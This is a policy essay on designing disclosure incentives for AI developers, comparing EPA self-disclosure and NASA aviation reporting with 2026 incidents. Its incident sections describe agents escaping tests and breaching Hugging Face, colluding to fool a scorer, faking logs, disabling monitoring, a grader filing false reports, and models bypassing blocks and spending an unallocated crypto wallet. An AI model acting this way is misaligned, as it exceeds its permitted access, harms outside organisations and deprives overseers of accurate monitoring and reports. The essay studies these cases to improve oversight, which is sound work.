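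Nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures under the policy between 1995 and 2020, according to an EPA figure quoted in the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor. EPA refused credit because of serious harm or endangerment fewer than a dozen times. One of those cases involved the evacuation of a surrounding community, and another involved the death of an employee. Refusals may be rare because EPA reads the exclusion narrowly, or because companies seldom disclose serious violations. EPA says its automated online portal resolves "more routine types of disclosures", which suggests that small violations make up much of the total. The policy's record is therefore good evidence that companies will disclose minor violations in return for lower penalties, but much weaker evidence about the events that worry AI regulators.

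An environmental auditor can measure a plant's discharge against the limit in an existing permit or regulation and tell the company whether it has broken the rule. No comparable rule limits how often a model may try to get round its restrictions in testing, so a developer could examine its logs carefully and find nothing that counts as a violation. A legislature could instead regulate the developer's own conduct, for instance by requiring it to keep agent logs for a year, restrict who can run an unreleased model or follow its published safety plan. The company could then confess to breaking one of those rules, but the bargain would still not cover dangerous behaviour that appeared while the company was following all of them.

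Some of EPA's nine conditions would also cause problems for AI developers. The second condition denies credit for anything that a legally required test reveals, so a law that made developers test for dangerous behaviour would also remove their discount for reporting what the tests found. The fifth works only if the company can correct the violation and show that it has. Replacing a faulty valve meets that condition, but retraining a model may only make the behaviour rarer or harder to detect. Withdrawing the model or cutting off its access to tools would be easier to verify. The seventh would count against a developer whose next model showed the same tendency within three years, although a regulator would especially want to know that the first fix had failed. The eighth excludes violations that may have presented an imminent and substantial endangerment, which could include a serious near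 miss.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can fine them or suspend their certificates, set up its reporting programme on 30 April 1975. An airline crash the year before had shown that parts of the aviation system were not sharing information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA soon concluded that it should not receive the reports itself. Under an agreement of August 1975, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, designed the Aviation Safety Reporting System and has run it ever since.

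Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, gives an example in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026). Another radio call blocked the part of a controller's message telling him to stay out of a busy airport's airspace, and he flew through a corner of it, believing he had clearance. No accident followed, but the same confusion could have caused a collision on another day. He reported the incident to NASA.

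The FAA's advisory circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles reports. The form has an identification strip with the reporter's details. NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It refers crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. It leaves the names on those reports. For all others, NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then deletes anything that could identify the reporter or the other parties. It passes urgent information to the FAA after removing the names, and publishes periodic findings from the reports.

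The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports, and a regulation bars it from using them in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. This restricts only the use of the reports, so the FAA may still act on what it learns elsewhere, for instance from a controller who saw the aircraft. If it then finds that the pilot broke a rule, the second protection applies. The FAA imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was the pilot's first finding of violation in five years. The pilot must also use the returned strip to prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it. A pilot who deliberately breaks a rule without committing a crime can therefore report in confidence, but can still be penalised if the FAA finds out another way.

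In antitrust and environmental law, a company that discloses gives up its chance of escaping notice, but a pilot who reports to NASA does not, because the report never identifies the pilot to the FAA. If p is the chance that the FAA learns of the violation from another source and F is the penalty, a pilot who keeps quiet faces an expected penalty of pF, while one who reports loses only the time it takes to fill in the form. Reporting is therefore the better choice even when p is small. AOPA notes that pilots often file to have the penalty waived. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. An earlier edition of the FAA's circular, from the 1980s, put the number of reports at over 42,000.

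This bargain is attractive for AI because it covers near misses, which cooperation credit largely ignores. But it depends on features of aviation that AI lacks. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on Accascina's CircleID article, pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without any report, whereas a body overseeing AI would have only what developers volunteered. The waiver is valuable to a pilot because radar might reveal the mistake anyway. If p is close to zero, so is pF, and even a slight fear that a report might leak would outweigh the waiver's benefit.

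Removing names also protects pilots far better than it would protect AI developers. Once NASA has deleted the name and flight details, a report of misheard radio instructions could have come from a great many people. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the model's size, the type of test and the month would often be enough for a competitor or journalist to guess which one filed a report. Deleting those details would leave little to learn from. Arnold and Llerena suggest combining reports, but that would hide a developer less well when there are so few companies.

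A closer copy of the aviation system would take reports from individuals. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical American industries and considered NASA's the gold standard among voluntary systems run by non-regulators. In the fuller version of their paper, they note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, and suggest that AI may also need several because knowledge of incidents could be spread along the supply chain. Engineers and business customers might report the many small failures that developers would never file. But NASA protects pilots mainly from the FAA, while an AI engineer would mainly need protection from an employer. If only two engineers had read the log of an incident, the company would know whom to suspect even if the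 receiver removed all identifying details from the report.

### Separating the receiver from the enforcer

Wei and Heim argue that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer what they know. An agency that cannot punish wins trust more easily. Regulators may also prefer not to invite reports that reflect badly on them, while other agencies have less to lose. They suggest building separate systems for the two purposes.

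The Antitrust Division and the EPA get confessions without a separate body to receive them. Each can waive the penalty itself, so a company knows what it will get in return. The Antitrust Division also needs the confession as evidence against the other conspirators. An AI developer that acted alone has nobody to give evidence against except its own staff, and an agency that wanted to understand the model's behaviour would have little use for a prosecution. This makes a separate receiver more suitable for near misses, if it has the technical skill to understand the reports. Accascina complains in CircleID that the Linux Foundation's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, one of several AI schemes that resemble aviation reporting, has no public body in NASA's role.

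A separate body that received reports would also need a rule that bound the enforcers. A report made only to an AI equivalent of NASA would generally not count as voluntary self-disclosure to the Justice Department, and prosecutors could use it as evidence unless a statute or regulation stopped them. The aviation rule restricts only the FAA's enforcement, so an AI version would have to cover federal prosecutors and state regulators too.

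Aviation's rule for referring crimes would be harder to copy. A pilot who misheard an instruction can be confident that NASA will not treat the report as a confession to a crime. If an agent broke out of a test and entered another company's network, the developer's lawyers and the receiver might both be unsure whether anyone had committed an offence. If the receiver had to forward every possible crime with names attached, the lawyers would advise against reporting such events. A workable scheme would have to define in advance which events the receiver must pass on, and require it to tell the developer first.

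## What developers disclosed in 2026, and what prompted them

In 2026 several AI developers published accounts of dangerous behaviour in their own models, although they had no equivalent of the EPA's audit discount or NASA's neutral receiver. Almost all of these accounts were public posts rather than reports to an authority, so few count as self-disclosure in the strict sense. They are still the best available evidence of why developers disclose dangerous behaviour when they could keep quiet.

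The table lists the main cases that became public between July and November 2026. Times in the third column are measured from the day the developer learned of the behaviour, where that date is known.

| What happened | Who noticed first | Days from developer's knowledge to disclosure | Did a law require disclosure? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents escaped a closed test and broke into Hugging Face (July) | Hugging Face | 1 from attribution, 24 from the first security alert | No | Outside investigation, subpoenas, California's lawsuit |
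| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during tests (from April) | Anthropic, on searching old test runs | 9 at most | No | Scrutiny from California's attorney general |
| OpenAI agents filled a dormant German wiki with posts (May) | Outside researchers made it public | OpenAI disclosed only after they did | No | OpenAI promised a disclosure framework |
| Meta's models entered outside organisations' systems (public by early September) | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |
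| OpenAI models took non-public data from Australian government websites (June) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | California cited it in its lawsuit |
| An OpenAI agent escaped during a training run (20 September) | OpenAI | 5 at most | Unclear | OpenAI paused some training and testing |
| An OpenAI model spent someone else's cryptocurrency (26 June) | OpenAI, in September | Roughly 12 to 45 | Unclear | OpenAI listed it publicly in October |
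| Agents working inside OpenAI disabled monitoring (disclosed in early October) | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | California cited it in its lawsuit |
| An OpenAI model used as a grader tried to file false reports (6 October) | OpenAI | 10 at most | Unclear | OpenAI listed it publicly |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test (October) | Cohere, another AI company | Cohere reported it | Unclear | Unclear |

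The first "No" relies on Jonathan Snow, an official at California's emergency services office, who told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported his remark and added that the state's law did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German cases either.

### Hugging Face and the five days before OpenAI came forward

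Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into its systems. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it did not know which model the agent ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the company had also contacted law enforcement.

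The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. The agents were not meant to reach the internet, but OpenAI said in its technical report of 26 August that they got out through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

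OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's own systems, but nobody connected it with the breach. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face again and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service during its investigation. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably involved, and made this public on 21 July.

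Who discovered the connection is now in dispute. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had found the anomalous activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. According to the technical report's chronology, OpenAI's tools raised the alert, but Hugging Face's records were needed to show what the agents had done.

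Either way, OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent after 20 July. Hugging Face had an address that pointed to OpenAI, and law enforcement had a complaint, so OpenAI would almost certainly have been detected even if it had not come forward. Because discovery was so close, federal prosecutors would probably not have treated a report made that day as voluntary.

The gap between attribution and disclosure is also only one day because it is counted from a late starting point. According to the technical report, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym, but they decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory, staff found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. The tests resumed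 on 7 July, and agents got back onto the internet the next day. OpenAI announced the breach 24 days after the June alert and about 56 days after the sighting in May.

If OpenAI had faced a 21-day deadline like the EPA's, starting on 26 May, it would have had to report by 16 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the clock had started on 27 June, the report would have been due on 18 July, two days after Hugging Face's announcement. The deadline would therefore have given useful warning only if the people who saw the agents' behaviour in May had recognised it as reportable. OpenAI concedes in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

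OpenAI made one prompt disclosure before the attack. On 6 July it told JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about the flaw its agents had exploited. Software companies have long-established customs for reporting a flaw to the vendor that can fix it, but OpenAI had no such custom for reporting that its agents had searched for the flaw, used it and shared it with one another.

### What the outside investigators could examine

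The 21 July announcement left a lot out. At a press event two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged questions about the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted OpenAI to release details of the hack so others in the industry could study them (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and then brought in METR and Redwood Research.

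Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim appears to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Mostly with the help of AI agents, the investigators read around 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw chains of thought, and no regulator had comparable access.

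OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the agents' first messages in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, whether OpenAI had investigated competently or whether its planned repairs were adequate. Their remit also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. They could not run the model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from a general description of its scope and terms, and it capped verbatim chain-of-thought extracts at thirty. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's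 models worth roughly $400,000.

These terms kept the investigators from examining who at OpenAI had seen the warnings and why the tests continued, which are the questions that matter most for liability. OpenAI answered part of this itself the same day, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with it. So the missed warnings were public, but because of the terms, only OpenAI had examined them. A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for allowing an independent investigation.

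METR itself thinks a complete investigation should go further and determine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, which could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). OpenAI moved some way towards this in November, when it announced a pilot programme giving METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

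Wijk and colleagues acknowledged a risk that their report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They wrote that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. An investigator who relies on the company's goodwill has to weigh candour about one incident against access to the next.

### The German wiki that OpenAI had not mentioned

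Unlike the Hugging Face case, the German wiki case suggests that OpenAI does not always disclose quickly once it understands what has happened. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described how AI agents had left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. Reuters tied the episode, which dated from May, to OpenAI.

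The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and said that within weeks it would publish rules for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning model behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). In a post on X, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

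Hugging Face had the staff to detect an intrusion and a strong reason to publicise it, whereas hardly anybody was using the wiki. OpenAI published an account of the Hugging Face breach after Hugging Face had announced it, but kept quiet about the wiki episode, which no victim had complained about. The missing standard may explain part of this, since staff may have thought that thousands of odd posts on an abandoned site did not matter much. The wiki episode was also less serious than the attack. But together the two cases are consistent with a developer that is more likely to disclose an incident when it is more likely to be exposed.

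In both cases, the public already knew about the event when OpenAI decided to disclose it. OpenAI added details about which models took part, how they got out, and what the company had missed. Those details are useful, and Hugging Face could not have produced them alone, but a discount for disclosure would have secured nothing more.

### Disclosure as exposure came closer

OpenAI published much more over the next six weeks. On 17 September it described six further incidents, the first under its new framework (Forlini, *Fortune*, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Associated Press, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). The same day, it announced that it was pausing training and evaluation of its most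 advanced models, five days after an agent escaped during a training run.

By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model looking for statistics got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, though it repeatedly questioned in its chain of thought whether this was ethical. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, reasoned that the owner had effectively abandoned the money, and spent some of it to finish its task. OpenAI discovered the purchase in September, about ten weeks later.

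Since July, outside researchers had shown with the wiki that they could reconstruct an episode from public traces. Alabama had subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California had opened a formal investigation in September. OpenAI was also telling affected organisations about its agents' intrusions, and any of them could have gone to the press. An event that affected someone else's systems was clearly more likely to be detected in September than in June, and OpenAI's disclosures increased as that likelihood rose.

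The timing also has a less cynical explanation. After the July breach, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of its training and evaluation traffic and searched millions of old runs, so it would have been finding more incidents in September whatever its motives. Fear of exposure would also predict a wave of disclosures at about that time, but it gives a company no reason to publish incidents that left no trace outside the company.

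### Disclosure that nobody forced

A few cases fit that description. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. It also disclosed that on 6 October a model it used to grade other models' work had tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Neither incident appears to have affected anyone outside the company. Both resemble the hypothetical case of the developer whose agent got past a network block a month before launch, and OpenAI made both public, the second within ten days. By then, though, it had promised a disclosure framework and several states were investigating it. A company in that position may publish a minor embarrassment to show that its new rules work, so the October reports are weak evidence of how it would behave without outside scrutiny.

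Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July is harder to explain by pressure. The fullest account used here comes from harmoniousdiscourse, a pseudonymous essayist who criticises voluntary disclosure in *The Courtesy Regime* but treats Anthropic fairly. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. An outside evaluation partner had misconfigured the tests, so the models had internet access in environments they had been told were isolated. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In another, the model worked out that its target was real and stopped.

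Without an order from any regulator, Anthropic searched old records and found three breaches in a single search. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic could probably have closed the review without telling the public. No reporting law would have applied. Judging by Arlen and Kraakman's analysis, liability will discourage such searches.

Self-interest may still have played a part. The evaluation partner could have learned what had happened, and the third organisation may have noticed something. If the story had come out later, during the uproar over OpenAI, concealment would have done Anthropic far more damage than usual. OpenAI's announcement had also made disclosure less damaging, because the second company to admit a problem doesn't look uniquely careless. A company can also benefit from the news that its models are powerful enough to break into real systems,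 a criticism that some people made of both developers at the time. That motive cannot explain much of OpenAI's later list, though, because disclosing a grader that files false reports does little to promote a company's models.

This evidence suggests that developers will sometimes disclose without being forced to, but all the unforced disclosures in the table came after Hugging Face had exposed one breach.

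### How the authorities responded

OpenAI disclosed more than any other developer and has faced the most serious consequences. In August a coalition of states wrote to the company demanding transparency, and Alabama later issued a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight" in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Members of Congress demanded key records, with little success, according to Mission Local. On 30 September a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, although Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The headline of a Fortune report by Forlini, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026), put the commercial cost to OpenAI in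 the millions.

California went furthest: its attorney general, Rob Bonta, demanded information from OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November for alleged unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment it should have known was flawed, while assuring the public that it had the tests under control. It wants court orders changing how OpenAI tests its models, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties.

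The penalties are small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts them at $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court might instead count, for example, every misleading statement as a violation, but the state's demands for profits and for control over OpenAI's testing are probably the larger threat. To offer OpenAI credit for disclosure, an authority would need the power to relax those demands.

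Lawyers at other developers have probably noticed that much of the state's case relies on OpenAI's own statements. The complaint cites the alert of 27 June, which OpenAI described in its technical report, as evidence that the company ignored a warning. During the state's investigation, OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state put that number on the third page of its complaint, and Infobae reported the admission in the headline *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). OpenAI was answering an investigation, so this was cooperation rather than self-disclosure, but the state still published the damaging information within weeks of receiving it.

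Bonta said the state is suing over both the conduct and what OpenAI held back. Only 27 of the 80 cases had been public. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its demand with a 14-page letter about events already in the news, and has otherwise produced mainly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of outside correspondence. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) described this as an accusation of stonewalling. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the suit appears to single it out for something every major AI lab has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

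Many other firms would probably read the lawsuit as a penalty for candour, even if the state is right. A developer that has told nobody about a closed-test incident sees a company that published detailed reports, brought in outside investigators and still ended up in court. It may also conclude that partial disclosure was the worst option, since OpenAI gave the state enough information to sue but too little to earn any goodwill. A developer could respond by disclosing everything at once or by disclosing nothing. In the calculation set out earlier, the lawsuit raises the expected cost of both a report and an exposed cover-up. If the probability of detection is high, the second effect outweighs the first and the suit encourages disclosure. If it is 5 per cent, the company discounts the cost of exposure by 95 per cent and the suit mostly encourages silence.

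Anthropic's experience is slightly reassuring. It published its three cases within nine days, and California has not sued it. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reported that Bonta said in September his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But Anthropic's incidents were much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, so the difference in treatment may have nothing to do with how it disclosed them.

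### The cases missing from the table

The table includes only cases that somebody disclosed. It omits any developer that found something alarming in its logs in 2026, told nobody and was never caught, and this distorts almost any conclusion drawn from it.

A list of disclosures makes candid companies look dangerous. Apart from the Hugging Face breach itself, six of the ten rows concern OpenAI. That could be because its models misbehave more, because it has searched harder or because outsiders have watched it more closely. The essay on Anthropic's case gives the example of a British government evaluation that began on 25 July and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models, two of them by OpenAI's. OpenAI said the rest came from another lab's models. When the essay was written, nobody had named that lab, and it had received no bad publicity.

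Even OpenAI's public list is incomplete. On 28 July the company wrote that it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on outside services. By November it had counted more than 80 losses of control, of which about a third were public. The November count covers a different category from the July cases, and it is OpenAI's own tally, not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. Some of the 53 unpublished cases may be trivial. But OpenAI has disclosed more than any other developer, and outsiders cannot tell how many cases the developers that have disclosed nothing may have found.

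The table also cannot be used to estimate the probability of detection, which determines whether cooperation credit can work. If outsiders had exposed two events that a developer was concealing, there might have been four concealed events in total, for a detection probability of 0.5, or forty, for a probability of 0.05. A modest discount could induce the developer to come forward in the first case, but almost no discount would in the second.

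The exposed cases suggest that detection often depended on luck. Hugging Face happened to have a security team good enough to catch the intruder. The German wiki happened to keep an edit history, and researchers happened to look at it about four months later. Anthropic's first breach went undiscovered for three months, and two of Anthropic's victims never noticed their breaches. All of these events left traces on somebody else's systems. An agent that misbehaves entirely inside the developer's own network leaves no such traces, and the only cases of this kind in the table are those OpenAI chose to publish.

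## Which model behaviour would have to be reported

In 2026, developers decided for themselves which incidents to publish. A disclosure bargain needs a firmer rule, because a developer must know before reporting that an event will qualify, and the authority must be able to reach the same answer. The definition of a "critical safety incident" in three US state laws might serve. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report such incidents, and according to Arnold and Llerena, they define the term identically.

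### The definition the states share

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, lists four kinds of event that count:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
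3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would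 be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Only the deception category can therefore apply before somebody is hurt or the damage is very large.

The deadlines differ more than the definition does.

| Law | When the period starts | Normal deadline | If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer discovers the incident | 15 days | 24 hours | In force |
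| New York RAISE Act | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 24 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer learns enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 24 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Developer learns enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 24 hours | Introduced in July 2026 |

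New York's deadlines come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Illinois's 72-hour rule appears in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and its 24-hour rule appears in McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm summary that predates the governor's signature.

The date a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than the number of days it allows. Suppose staff see suspicious logs on 1 March and finish investigating on 20 March. If "discovering" an incident means confirming it, the California report is due on 4 April. The New York report would be due by 4 March if the logs alone supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

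### The federal bill and the European definition

The proposed federal *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the four categories but removes the injury requirement from two of them. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any "loss of control" of the model would be reportable even if nobody is hurt. The deception category is almost identical to the one in the state laws.

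The bill's list of definitions does not include loss of control, which leaves the term's meaning open to dispute. A model that breaks out of its test environment has plainly escaped a restriction. A developer's lawyers could reply that the company never lost control, because it could have shut the model down at any moment and chose to let the test continue. OpenAI made roughly that choice after its security alert of 27 June. If the alert showed a loss of control, the bill's deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

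The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents without undue delay. Unlike the American definitions, the EU's has no 50-person or billion-dollar threshold and covers violations of rights. However, it covers dangerous model behaviour only once that behaviour has led to one of these harms. Wei and Heim also consider the definition somewhat ambiguous.

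### Testing the Hugging Face breach

The breach fell outside the state categories that depend on death, injury or a billion dollars of damage. The remaining category is deception, which Arnold and Llerena divided into three elements in July.

They thought it was debatable whether the models had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to finish their developer's test with stolen information. But they might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and no public information at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. According to Mission Local, the outside investigators later reported, on 26 August, that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much more like deception. A lawyer could still object that the agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, and that a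 scorer is neither a control nor a monitor.

The second element requires the behaviour to have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and Arnold and Llerena considered this arguably met. The agents were in an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.

They expected the remaining element, a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, to be the hardest to satisfy. The breach hurt nobody, far short of 50 casualties, and did limited financial damage. But the conduct that the statute lists under catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. The statute does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk, so a developer could choose one that already assumed its models were good at hacking.

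California's emergency services office said on 10 August, 16 days before the faked logs became public, that the breach fell below the reporting threshold. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Mission Local did not report which element of a reportable incident the office thought was missing.

The spokesperson described the breach as a cybersecurity incident. Wei and Heim distinguish security, which protects an AI system from outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. By that distinction, Hugging Face had a security incident, but OpenAI had a safety incident, the kind SB 53 is about.

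### Four harder cases

The Hugging Face breach at least had a victim. The events that a disclosure bargain would be most useful for often do not.

If a developer tests whether its model will lie to its overseers and the model lies, all the American definitions exclude the lie from the deception category. This is sensible, because otherwise the developers that tested hardest would file the most reports and look the worst. But the exclusion depends on what the developer designed the test to elicit, and the developer may not have to explain that until afterwards. A company could therefore describe an ordinary coding test as a test of honesty once the model had misbehaved in it.

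A dangerous capability may also appear without any incident. For example, a test might show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, though no user has asked it to. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's law does not require a company to report a specific and substantial danger of this kind to the emergency services office, although it protects an employee responsible for assessing such risks who reports the danger to the attorney general. The company's own account would come later, in a public report at release or in its confidential quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments. California lets the developer specify a different reasonable schedule for those summaries, while New York's office must agree to any change.

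Sabotage inside the company comes closest to the states' deception category. In the October case, OpenAI's internal agents suppressed alerts from the company's own monitoring while doing ordinary work, so the only part of the definition in serious doubt would be whether they increased catastrophic risk. However, the agents also switched monitoring off, which may not be deceptive if done openly. The definition would not cover a model that was assigned to safety research and quietly spoiled its experiments, because it would be deceiving its developer without touching any control or monitor.

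In the last case, an agent tries to send a copy of the model's weights to an outside server, and a firewall blocks it. Nothing left the company and nobody was hurt, so the state laws would require a report only if the attempt involved deception and showed increased catastrophic risk. The federal bill would require a report if the agent had no permission to open the weights, because unauthorised access alone is enough. It probably would not require one if the agent had legitimate access and the firewall stopped only the transfer.

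This table gives the likeliest reading of each text.

| Event | State laws | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No, according to California | Probably, as a loss of control | Only if the harm was serious |
| Deception in a test built to elicit it | No | No | No |
| Dangerous capability, no incident | No | No | No |
| Internal agents suppress monitoring | Only if it shows increased catastrophic risk | Probably, if that counts as a loss of control | Only if serious harm followed |
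| Firewall blocks the theft of weights | Only with deception and increased catastrophic risk | Only if the agent's access was unauthorised | No |

Near misses are the largest omission. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 per cent caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as frequent as harmful events. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a definition limited to incidents that cause injury would exclude nearly all the evidence.

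### Narrow and clear, or broad and early

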